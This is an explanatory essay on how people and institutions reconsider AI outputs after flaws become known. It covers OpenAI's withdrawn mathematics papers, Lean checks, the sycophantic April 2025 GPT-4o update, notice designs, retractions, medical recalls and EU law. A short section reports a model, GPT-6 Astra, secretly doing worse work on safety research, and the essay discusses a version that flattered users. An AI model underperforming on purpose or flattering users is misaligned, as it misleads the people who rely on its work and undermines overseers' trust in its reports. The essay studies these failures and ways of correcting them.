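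OpenAI withdrew three mathematics papers, each with an explanation of the gap in it, according to a Chinese news report, 金融界's *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议* (2026). It also revised 14 others, repairing proofs, correcting statements and clarifying assumptions. A spokesperson said the company tries to correct errors promptly and withdraws papers it can't fix.

Readers of these manuscripts had a much easier task than ChatGPT's users in April 2025. They didn't have to work out which version had written a paper, because OpenAI named the affected papers and kept them in one public place. *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* had also stated that the repository would have a procedure for revisions. Most readers had had less than a day to build on the results.

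The 17 withdrawn or revised manuscripts make up 2.4% of the release. The share with errors may be higher, because nobody could have read all 722 papers closely in a day. Mathematicians therefore had to decide how far to trust the rest.

### How mathematicians treated the rest

Many early reactions were admiring. The blog Proofs and Prompts began collecting reactions on 8 October, the day after the withdrawals, in *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026). Tim Santens called the results "almost unbelievable" and singled out the quasi-Riemann theorem, a partial result towards the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns where a function linked to prime numbers equals zero. Roman Sauer recognised one of his own favourite techniques in the solutions to two very different problems and called the solutions "deeply creative".

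These reactions show that one error in the release did not stop some specialists from taking other papers seriously. They cannot establish what most mathematicians thought, because the blog's hosts asked for gut feelings and people chose whether to contribute. A mathematician can also admire an idea without having checked the proof.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reacted similarly in *The Mathocalypse* (2026). In an update on 9 October, he wrote that he had no doubt mathematicians could do new things with the new ideas in the papers if they came to understand them. He also rejected a statement in which a group called the Association for Human Mathematics wrote that "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done."

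According to 金融界, the association's statement objected to OpenAI posting more than 700 documents at once, which it called a display of power. The statement urged mathematicians to stop working with the company, and Terence Tao, a Fields Medal winner, shared it. Although it came out on the day of the withdrawals, the reported complaint wasn't about the error. It concerns general opinion of OpenAI and future dealings with it, and would apply even if all 722 proofs were correct.

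DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, objected to the whole release in November, calling it "industrial pollution". They argue that mathematicians come to believe a theorem by reading it, criticising it and absorbing it into their own work, and that posting a manuscript does none of this. Their doubt covers the existing manuscripts, but the withdrawals can't have been its main cause, because they and Alan Perlis made the same argument about proofs nearly fifty years earlier. A survey that counted them among people who distrusted the papers after the error would wrongly attribute their long-held view to the error.

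*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) separated the manuscripts by how much they depended on unchecked work. It called the 14 repairs "normal in frontier math" but pointed to a 62-page proof that relied on two other new results from the release, which nobody had yet confirmed. The proof is about a version of Hilbert's tenth problem, which asks whether an algorithm can always decide if an equation has a solution in fractions.

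The sign error had just shown why this matters, since it invalidated two papers besides the one that contained it. If each of the three arguments behind the Hilbert result had, say, an independent 95% chance of being right, the chance that all three were right would be only about 86%.

*What the Machine Invented* (2026) makes a similar distinction in a study of 38 groups of manuscripts from the release. It extracts new mathematical methods that could be useful elsewhere, and marks which headline proofs it did not check independently and which rest on other unverified manuscripts. A method can be worth learning even if a proof that uses it fails. Ana could likewise keep the list of costs to consider from Saturday's reply and discard the figures.

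Among these writers, the error prompted or reinforced efforts to sort the papers by reliability more than it caused a general loss of confidence. Mathematicians are unusually well prepared to do this because they are used to proofs that need repairs and can ask which step depends on which. Most people with an AI answer can't tell which parts of it depend on others.

### What a computer check adds

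OpenAI released some of the proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. If a proof passes, its conclusion follows even if the model that wrote it has flaws, so news of a flaw would be no reason to doubt the conclusion.

Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about the language, reports that about 45% of the manuscripts came with some Lean code and that none of the three withdrawn ones did. This is very weak evidence that the checked papers were safer. The three withdrawals had one cause, so they count as one error, and an error in a randomly chosen manuscript would have had about a 55% chance of being in one without Lean code. The way Lean works is a better reason to trust the checked papers.

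Lean only checks the theorem as written in code, which may differ from the one in the paper. Xena illustrates this with two lines that look like Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. The coded statement is false because Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean would accept the statement as well formed but reject any proof of it. A mistake that made a theorem too easy to prove would be more dangerous, because Lean could then accept a proof of the wrong theorem.

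Of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, around 38 had code that did not state the paper's main result. In one example, the paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, a question open since 1960, but the main theorem in the code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had not claimed that the code stated the main result, but someone who saw "checked in Lean" next to the title could still have trusted that result too much.

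The quasi-Riemann proof has much stronger support. Leech and colleagues report that its formal statement is nine lines long and uses the standard library's definition of the function, so a reader can easily see what the code proves. Someone outside OpenAI also repeated the check. For many other papers, people had not compared the two statements or compiled the code themselves by 12 November, although Xena found no reason to expect those tests to fail.

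A check by another model can be misleading when there is no formal proof. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes an AI-assisted proof of the Manin constant conjecture, which concerns elliptic curves. Twelve rounds of checks with models from Anthropic and OpenAI found no error in an early draft, but a specialised tool called OSVerify then found one. OSVerify also found a mistake in each of eleven OpenAI preprints on central problems, all missed by OpenAI's own review. Experts confirmed the mistakes, and the main conclusions still held after revision.

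These eleven cases were selected because they succeeded, so they don't give an error rate for AI-written mathematics. All the arguments needed correcting, but their main conclusions held up. People who hear of an error often treat a flaw in the argument as evidence that the conclusion is false. A reader who dropped these conclusions on learning of the mistakes would have mistaken an undercutting defeater for a rebutting one.

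### Poor work that nobody noticed

In November 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its model GPT-6 Astra had done worse work on some safety research without revealing that it was doing so. Researchers who had already used the model's work to decide which ideas to pursue had the most reason to review its earlier answers.

After learning that a model hid poor work, researchers should doubt its failures, because it may have made only a weak attempt at the ideas that didn't work. This is nearly the opposite of the correction for flattery, which is to doubt the model's approval.

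Suppose that 30% of research ideas are good. A model that works properly gets 80% of the good ideas to work and appears to get 10% of the bad ones to work. At half that performance, the figures are 40% and 5%. These numbers are invented, but they show where the doubt belongs:

| What happened when the model tried the idea | Chance the idea is good, normal work | Chance the idea is good, poor work |
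|---|---|---|
| It seemed to work | 77% | 77% |
| It failed | 9% | 21% |

The successes are as strong evidence as before, because the poor work reduced true and false successes in the same proportion. The failures are weaker evidence, so an abandoned idea is more than twice as likely to be good as the researchers had thought. But people are least likely to revisit abandoned ideas, because no one is using a result that would remind them of the idea.

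Reopened projects would therefore be the clearest sign that a disclosure of this kind had affected confidence in past work. A laboratory could compare the number of failed attempts it repeated, with another model or by hand, with the number it normally repeats. If it only stopped giving the model safety research or monitored it more closely, it would protect its future work but leave the old conclusions in place.

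### Why usage totals can't reveal doubt about old answers

ChatGPT's growth is a poor test of whether people minded the April update. Between the end of March and early August 2025, the service added an average of about 11 million weekly users each week. If 10 million people had left in a single week because of the announcement, ordinary growth would have hidden it.

Users who stayed may have done so from habit. A participant in Ryser's survey wrote that hallucinations had "made me a bit suspicious, but I still don't use ChatGPT any less." Others have no good alternative, for example because their employer pays for only one chatbot or they expect competitors to have similar faults. In each case, trust could fall without any change in use.

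The company also can't see most re-checking. If Ana phones a cart owner, the call doesn't appear in any ChatGPT statistic. Asking ChatGPT to review Saturday's reply would count as extra use, even though she asked because she doubted the reply. A disclosure that made many people re-check old answers could therefore raise traffic for a few days.

Even a sharp drop in ChatGPT usage in May 2025 would have shown at most prospective recalibration, a change in how much users trusted its future answers. Some people might have left because they disliked the publicity, while keeping every plan and belief they had taken from ChatGPT. The survey participant who considered giving up ChatGPT after having it summarise many texts could have done so and kept using the summaries.

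### Data that could

A company could learn much more from its records of individual conversations than from its totals. Ryser and colleagues recommend comparing survey answers with chat logs, and following users over time to see how software updates affect their trust. Neither would need new technology, but the company alone holds most of the logs.

During part of the rollout on 24 and 25 April 2025, some users had the update while others still had the earlier version. If OpenAI chose the first group more or less at random, the two groups would have been alike in most other ways. OpenAI could have compared how often each group returned to its conversations from those two days, before and after the announcement.

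Suppose that before the announcement, users reopened 5.0% of conversations with the updated version and 4.8% of the others. In the week after it, they reopened 3.0% and 2.6%. Both shares fell because people lose interest in old chats, but the gap grew from 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points, so the announcement would account for roughly 0.2 points. Without the earlier measurement, an analyst might attribute the whole 0.4 points to doubt, even though some of the gap already existed because people liked flattering conversations and returned to them more.

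This comparison would miss some doubt if users couldn't tell which version had answered them, because they might re-check conversations from both versions equally and the gap wouldn't grow. The company would also have to compare the total number of reopened chats with the number in a normal week, allowing for the age of the chats.

People may reopen a chat because they doubt the advice or because they want to follow it. A better measure of doubt would be the number of conversations in which someone asked the same question again, requested sources for an earlier claim or pasted in an old reply for review. Software could count these and report only totals, so that no employee had to read private conversations. Researchers still could not tell from the logs what people believed or whether they had checked elsewhere.

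A survey could fill that gap if it began before the flaw became public. Researchers would ask many users to save a recent AI answer that mattered to them, along with its date. Users would report how strongly they believed the answer's main claim, how good the answer seemed, and whether they had acted on it. After a disclosure, researchers would repeat these questions and ask whether users had heard of the flaw, thought it affected their answer, or checked the answer with someone else. Ratings from users whose answers came from unaffected versions would show how much ratings drift anyway.

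The survey would have to be large. In the earlier illustration, about 1.7% of affected users gave up a choice based on an old answer. In a group of 187, the number in Ryser's results, that would be about three people. Among 2,000 it would be 33, enough to estimate the share at between roughly 1.1% and 2.2%, but too few to compare different kinds of users.

Some of the records for the mathematics manuscripts are already public. OpenAI's repository has a history of corrections, and outsiders can publish their own checks. Researchers could count how many people examined the papers that shared methods with the three withdrawn ones, and compare this with the number who examined unrelated papers on equally famous problems. More checks on the related papers after 7 October would be direct evidence that news of one error had led readers to check other results it might affect.

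## Which notices lead people to reconsider old answers

Ana learned on Wednesday only that OpenAI had withdrawn a version of GPT-4o that flattered users. The company could have sent her a more useful notice. The table lists five kinds that researchers have tested, with wording she might have received.

| Kind of notice | What Ana might have read | What most tests measured |
|---|---|---|
| General warning | ChatGPT can make mistakes | Opinions after a later conversation |
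| Apology or explanation | We're sorry, we relied too much on thumbs-up ratings | Trust and continued use |
| News of an update | We have replaced the model | Trust in later answers |
| Comparison of versions | Here is how each version judged the same plan | Which version people chose |
| Correction | Carts usually take three years to pay for themselves, not one | Belief in the earlier claim |

Only tests of corrections regularly measure whether people stop believing something an AI has already told them. Any other type of notice could succeed on the measure used to test it even if nobody reopened an old chat.

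### General warnings

Most people already know that AI makes mistakes, so a warning that only repeats this gives them little reason to act. In a May 2025 survey of 1,503 US adults, 70% said that generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026, *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*). Respondents also highlighted the words they liked or disliked in sample messages about AI errors. They disliked general warnings and preferred messages that told them to check the results. The exercise measured only which wording they liked, and people may like a message without following it.

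People may also stop noticing a warning that never changes. Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026), in *CRIDIT*, recorded 15 sessions in which people used a chatbot for hiring, financial or legal work. The software estimated each person's trust from their ratings and whether they adopted the chatbot's answers, and displayed a fixed warning when it seemed too high. When the warning appeared alone, the estimate stayed the same in 21 of 26 cases. The study was small and did not assign the warnings at random, so this result is only suggestive.

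A fuller warning can work well if it comes before the conversation. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) tested such a warning in two experiments with Americans. Some participants first read that language models can have motives other than accuracy, can be instructed to persuade, and may emphasise one side of an issue. Everyone then discussed politics with an AI instructed to change their mind. In one experiment, 1,992 people discussed housing with GPT-4.1, and in the other, 1,216 discussed one of fifteen topics with Grok 4.5.

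Without the warning, people's opinions moved an average of 8.4 points towards the AI's side on a 100-point scale. The warning cut this shift by 48%, with a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. It lowered trust in generative AI by only 0.8 points, a drop that could be due to chance, and the results make a drop of more than about 2.4 points unlikely. A company therefore has little reason to fear that one such warning would turn people against AI in general.

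In the second experiment, some people also read which side the AI would argue for, but this made no clear difference. The general warning reduced the shift by 3.2 points and the more specific one by 3.5. Each estimate had a margin of error of more than 3 points, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate advantage for either warning.

These participants could judge each argument with the warning in mind, whereas Ana had accepted ChatGPT's arguments four days before she learned of the flaw. But an early warning doesn't always help. In the autocomplete experiments, warnings didn't prevent the shift in opinion, whether they came before or after the writing. A company could still place a warning at the top of a saved chat, where the user would see it before rereading the reply, though nobody appears to have tested this.

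### Apologies, explanations and news of an update

*Trust Development and Repair in AI-Assisted Decision-Making during Complementary Expertise* (Pareek, Velloso and Goncalves, 2024) compared several messages an AI might give after making errors. In the study, 300 people judged whether a simulated AI had correctly identified shapes or animals. Some were familiar, such as a circle or a cat. With the others, which were invented shapes or obscure species, participants had to decide how far to trust the AI.

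The AI was right in 80% of the first ten rounds, 20% of the next ten and 80% of the last ten. Before the last ten, one group got no message. The others read an apology, a denial that the AI was at fault, a promise to do better, or a statement that its underlying model had been updated.

During the bad rounds, average trust on a seven-point scale fell from 3.9 to 3.2 for shapes and from 4.4 to 3.7 for animals. News of an update restored trust the most. People who read it ended up about 0.7 points more trusting than those who got no message, and more trusting than they had been at the start. The apology came second, though it clearly beat only the denial, which came last.

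The AI was equally accurate in every group's last ten rounds, and no more accurate than in the first ten. Yet the people who read about an update trusted it more than they had at the start. This may help a company keep its users, but it does little to help someone who has an old answer. The message gave people a reason to trust the next identification but not to go back to the bad rounds, and the researchers didn't ask them to.

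Studies of apologies and explanations have the same gap. In *Who's Sorry Now* (2025), 162 people compared apologies from chatbots. They generally preferred apologies that explained the error, but after a biased answer they preferred one that acknowledged their feelings, and after a made-up answer they had no clear preference. TU Dortmund, a German university, describes an experiment with 261 people in which apologies and explanations restored trust about equally well, but more people kept using the system after an explanation. Continued use is a poor measure of success for a look-back notice, which tells people which of their existing results may be wrong, because the best response may be to stop relying on some of them.

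An explanation of the flaw is more useful to Ana than an apology, which doesn't help her work out which parts of the reply to check. If she reads that the model learned too much from thumbs-up ratings, she can infer that its praise deserves more doubt than its arithmetic.

### Showing how two versions differ

A company could let people see the flaw for themselves. In *Assessing Policy Updates*, the grid-game study described earlier, 69 people learned only that the player had been updated. The others watched the old and new versions play a board side by side and chose between them. For 62 people, it was the board on which they had just corrected the player's moves. For 76 it was a random board, and for 73 it was the board on which the two versions' scores differed most.

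The largest-difference boards helped people notice that an update had made the player worse overall much more than the corrected boards did. Everyone who chose had read that this could happen, so the general caution wasn't enough. People shown the largest differences also ended up with better players, averaging 9.8 points, compared with 9.0 for the random-board group and 8.1 for those shown nothing. Yet they were no more satisfied with the demonstrations than people who saw the corrected boards, so a company that chose demonstrations by user satisfaction could easily pick the less informative kind.

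The corrected boards were better for a narrower question. When an update had improved play on a board, 90% of the people who watched that board chose correctly, compared with 78% of those who watched the largest-difference board. Someone reconsidering an old answer needs both kinds of comparison. A striking example would show Ana what was wrong with the April version, and a second reply to her question would show how much the flaw might have affected Saturday's verdict.

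Business advice is harder to compare than moves in a game. The players in the study earned points by rules that everyone knew, but nobody can score two opinions of a coffee cart at a glance, and most people would probably prefer the flattering one. A demonstration should therefore use a question whose answer is obvious. If Ana saw the April version praise the excrement-on-a-stick business as genius, she would recognise the fault at once. The version used for comparison must also be sound, but the one OpenAI restored was too sycophantic as well.

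### Correcting a particular answer

*Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (Sen and Lee, 2026) provides the most direct evidence about past answers. In the study, 120 people chatted with Drew, a friendly chatbot that made a false health claim, such as that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron. After more small talk, a web page, a chatbot presented as an expert, or Drew itself corrected the claim. The correcting source asked participants for their reasons, gave evidence against the claim and invited them to reflect.

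| Who corrected the claim | Fall in belief (seven-point scale) | Trust in Drew afterwards (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Web page | 2.6 | 4.8 |
| Expert chatbot | 3.0 | 4.8 |
| Drew | 2.8 | 5.6 |

In Sen and Lee's study, belief fell by about the same amount whoever made the correction. This fits the results of the conspiracy experiments, which used claim-by-claim rebuttals. But all of Sen and Lee's groups received a correction, so part of the fall may have come from asking people the same question twice. The correction also arrived within minutes.

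The chatbot Drew had higher credibility when it corrected itself. Sen and Lee conclude that self-correction is the only method that leaves a chatbot's credibility undamaged. But they measured trust only at the end, so admitting the error may have increased trust in Drew rather than just preserved it. Some participants took the correction as a sign that Drew learns from its mistakes, though one corrected claim about spinach is weak evidence of that. A company could reasonably let its chatbot deliver corrections, since users will see them there, but it should expect some people to trust the chatbot's other answers more as a result.

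Corrections can also lower trust. In Ding and colleagues' sessions, estimated trust rose after five of nine corrections and fell after three. It may have fallen because some people had not noticed the error until it was corrected, and for them, lower trust may have been the right response.

### Retracted research

When a scientific journal retracts a paper with unreliable results, it publishes a notice and usually marks the paper online. This reaches people who look the paper up again, but not those who read it years ago and don't return to it. Researchers can trace where a retracted result was used by finding later papers that cite it.

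Retraction does not always reduce citations. *Characteristics of retracted articles in ophthalmology* reports a median of four citations before retraction and one afterwards, counting from a year after the notice. Part of that drop may have happened because papers attract less attention as they age. Putting the word "retraction" in the title made no clear difference. *Citations of microRNA Biomarker Articles That Were Retracted* reports that other researchers cited 621 of 792 papers after their retraction, and that 30% of the papers got more citations afterwards than before.

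A citation of a retracted paper can be a criticism of it, but few seem to be. *Reducing the residue of retractions in evidence synthesis* cites research showing that, in biomedicine, over 94% of citations made after a paper's retraction do not mention the retraction.

In *Investigating the impact of trial retractions on the healthcare evidence ecosystem*, Xu, Fan and colleagues (2025) found 1,330 retracted clinical trials and 847 systematic reviews that had used their data. To measure how much the retracted results had affected later conclusions, they recalculated 3,902 meta-analyses, which combine results from several trials, without the retracted ones. The direction of the effect changed in 8.4% of the meta-analyses, and statistical significance changed in 16.0%. Most conclusions held, as a belief based on a ChatGPT answer does when another source independently confirms it. Meta-analyses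 with fewer trials were more likely to change.

The retracted trials had distorted the conclusions of a minority of reviews, but evidence from 68 such reviews reached 157 medical guideline documents. Yet according to *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine*, only 5% of systematic reviews were corrected after a retraction.

Reviews that cite retracted trials may go uncorrected because their authors haven't heard about the retractions. Avenell, Bolland and colleagues tested this in a randomised trial, *Effect of Alerting Authors of Systematic Reviews and Guidelines*. They emailed authors who had cited 27 retracted trials from one research group, and varied how many co-authors they contacted and whether they also told the journal's editor. The Publication Plan's *retracted papers are we doing enough to put discredited research to rest* (2023) reports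 that just over half of the authors replied. In 44% of cases, the researchers judged that removing the retracted trials would probably weaken the conclusions substantially. Writing to more co-authors brought more replies but no more corrections.

These authors got a personal message naming the bad source and the publication that relied on it, which is more than ChatGPT's users got in April 2025. They also had professional reputations to protect. But they still had to redo an analysis and persuade a journal to publish the change. A notice about past answers may fail in the same way if it leaves users to make all the corrections themselves.

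People who use AI to check an old answer could get the same error again. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) found that the training datasets it measured lacked the official corrections to EU laws and internet standards, and the retraction notices for scientific papers. When the prompt included a label pointing out the correction, the larger models chose the corrected version. A similar label on a saved AI answer could warn its owner and any model that later reads it.

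### Recalled medical results

Hospitals can do more than journals because they keep lists of patients. In a look-back exercise, a hospital identifies people who may have received a wrong result or poor treatment, contacts them and checks again.

Between 1997 and 2005, a laboratory in Newfoundland, Canada, made errors in tests that help decide whether a breast cancer patient should get hormone-blocking treatment. The health authority sent stored tissue from about 1,000 patients to a hospital in Toronto for retesting, and nearly 400 results changed. More than 100 patients needed different treatment, and some had died before they could learn of the error. Because the tissue had been stored, doctors could replace doubtful results with better ones.

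The authority was much worse at telling people about the problem. Some patients first heard of it from the news, and the authority was still finding others years later because it had no complete list. A public inquiry criticised its communication in 2009.

In 2018, a health trust in Belfast recalled about 2,500 patients who were still in a neurologist's care, and later recalled people already discharged. Starting with current patients made sense because a wrong diagnosis could still be affecting their treatment. About one in five diagnoses were found to be unsafe to rely on.

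In 2016 Theranos, an American blood-testing company, told regulators that it had voided all the 2014 and 2015 results from its Edison device. It also sent doctors and patients tens of thousands of corrected reports, some of them for tests run on other machines. Theranos could identify which results to withdraw because laboratory records linked them to a device and a date, a kind of link that saved chats lack.

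If Theranos voided a patient's 2014 blood test, a new test in 2016 could show the patient's current condition, but not what the 2014 test should have shown. The patient might already have changed medicines because of the voided result. According to Arizona's attorney general, Theranos voided or corrected about a tenth of the 7.9 million results it had sold in the state. No published study seems to have tracked how many patients or doctors reconsidered a decision.

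### A look-back notice for a model version

An AI company could combine the best parts of these recalls. It can contact its account holders, as a hospital contacts patients, and it could record which version gave each answer, as Theranos's laboratory recorded the device used for each test. Unlike Theranos, it can also rerun old questions on the flawed version and study the errors, if it keeps that version.

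The company would first identify the period and the kinds of question the flaw affected. For the April update, it would record when each user received the new model, when the Sunday change to the system prompt took effect, and when the earlier version returned. Testers would then compare the flawed version with a sounder one on many kinds of request. They should also test the versions released just before and after it, or the notice could leave out answers from the flattering March version.

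Next, software would match those findings to saved answers. This is easy if the company labelled each reply with the model version, but hard if it has to reconstruct the route of each request from server logs. The company won't be able to find some answers because users deleted the chat or pasted the text elsewhere. If another business built a product on the model, the AI company may not know who read the answers, so it would have to rely on that business to pass the warning on.

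The company should then rank the matches by what the user could still lose. Recent questions about medication or savings should come before requests for birthday poems, and decisions the user can still reverse should come before those they can't. For a sycophantic version, software should also look for replies that agreed with the user's stated views, including pessimistic ones.

The notice should appear in the old chat as well as in a message, so that someone who returns months later will see it. Ana's could read: "On 26 April you asked about a coffee cart. The version that answered you praised plans too easily. Its approval is weak evidence that your plan is sound, and nobody has checked the one-year figure." This separates the praise from the figure and doesn't imply that the cart is a bad idea.

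Finally, the company should help correct the answer. It could give a sourced figure for how long carts take to pay for themselves, or add what the reply left out, such as how many carts close in their first year. If it can't find the right answer, it should name a suitable person to ask. A new answer from the current model is cheaper, but it needs sources the user can check.

Fixing a model does not lead people to reconsider its old answers. *Habermolt* (2026) describes the same problem on a platform where AI agents take part in public debates on people's behalf. When a user corrects an agent's understanding of their views, the platform updates the agent's memory, but the agent's earlier contributions stay the same unless the user finds and revises each one. More active agents therefore leave more to revise. Most users made no revisions.

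### How many people to notify

Notifying everyone who got an answer from a flawed version would bury the important notices. As an example with invented numbers, suppose the version wrote a million saved answers, each to a different person, and 20,000 of them could still lead to a serious mistake. A broad filter for deciding whom to notify might catch 90% of those 20,000 and wrongly flag 5% of the rest, while a strict one might catch 70% and wrongly flag 1%.

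| Who gets a notice | Notices sent | Share that are important | Important answers missed | Users' time, at five minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 1,000,000 | 2% | 0 | 83,000 hours |
| People found by the broad filter | 67,000 | 27% | 2,000 | 5,600 hours |
| People found by the strict filter | 23,800 | 59% | 6,000 | 2,000 hours |

The broad filter takes 3,600 more hours of users' time than the strict one and reaches 4,000 more people with an important answer. If one in ten of those people avoids a mistake as a result, users spend nine hours for each mistake avoided. That is worthwhile if the mistake would have been losing a deposit, but not if it would have been choosing a dull restaurant.

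The calculation assumes that people respond equally well to every notice. Hospital staff who hear too many false alarms start to ignore them, a problem known as alarm fatigue. Similarly, a user who gets five pointless notices about recipes may delete the sixth, about a drug interaction. A company could keep the broad filter and still avoid much of this problem by sending direct messages only for the highest-ranked answers and only labeling the others.

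People who receive no notice may become too confident in their old answers. A 2020 study by Gordon Pennycook and colleagues found that putting warnings on some false headlines made people more likely to believe the false headlines that had no warning. Likewise, the 6,000 people the strict filter missed might conclude that the company had checked their answers and found them sound. Each public announcement should therefore state which versions and kinds of question the company searched, and warn that the search will have missed some affected answers.

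Notices could also make people too distrustful. A user who reads that one answer was flattery may discard a useful warning from the same conversation, or stop using chatbots for tasks they do well. The warning experiments are somewhat reassuring, but they tested a single message about AI persuasion, not repeated news that answers the user had received were wrong. Naming the affected part of an answer should reduce this risk, because people can then distrust that part without rejecting the rest.

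To send any of these notices, the company must search private conversations. Software can sort chats by topic and stakes without showing them to employees, but the resulting list of people who asked about debt or illness would be sensitive. The company could reduce the risk by running the search inside each account and deleting the results afterwards. An email headed "Your question about HIV treatment" could also reveal a secret to anyone who sees the screen, so the company should write only that an old answer needs attention and show the details after the user logs in.

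Users who turn off chat history or delete conversations give up some of this protection. A company shouldn't keep their chats just in case it needs to recall an answer. It could offer a download that includes the model version and date of each reply, so people can check their own copies against a public list of flaws.

### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act places its main duties to correct faults on providers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness. Under Article 20, a provider with reason to think that its system does not comply with the Act must immediately fix, withdraw, disable or recall it. The provider must also inform distributors and, where applicable, the organisations that use the system. If the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, the provider must investigate the cause and tell the authorities.

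None of this requires the provider to contact everyone who received a faulty output. The Act defines a recall as getting the system back from its users, taking it out of service or disabling it, so a provider could fully recall a system while all its past answers remained in use. High-risk systems must also log their operation, and providers must keep the logs under their control for at least six months. Six months would have been long enough for the April flaw, but in Xu and colleagues' study, the median time from a retracted trial's publication to its retraction was 21 months.

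A general chatbot that comments on a coffee cart would normally fall outside the high-risk category. Makers of the most powerful general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents to regulators, but it does not require them to tell users. The high-risk duties were due to apply to most such systems from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them to as late as December 2027.

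The EU's new Product Liability Directive lets people claim compensation when a defective product causes death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, property damage or data loss. It treats software, including AI, as a product, but it applies only to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, so it doesn't apply to the April 2025 update. People can't claim for a purely financial loss, so Ana couldn't use it to recover a deposit even if the same thing happened in 2027.

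Someone who stopped taking medication on a flattering chatbot's advice might have a stronger case. A court would first have to decide whether the software was defective or had only given bad information, since information is not a product under the directive's preamble. The directive also lets a court order a company to disclose relevant records once the claim looks plausible, which could help the person get evidence.

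The directive does not require companies to send look-back notices, and it could make them either more or less willing to do so. A prompt notice might prevent an injury and the resulting claim. But courts may consider a recall or similar safety measure when judging whether a product was defective, so a company's lawyers might advise it to announce as little as possible.

The EU's general product safety rules offer a better template. A company that recalls a dangerous consumer product must directly notify every affected customer it can identify. Lawmakers wrote these rules mainly for physical goods, and it is uncertain how far they cover chatbots. A similar duty for AI answers would also have to require companies to record which version wrote each reply. Otherwise, a company that couldn't identify who had received the affected answers could meet the duty without notifying anyone.
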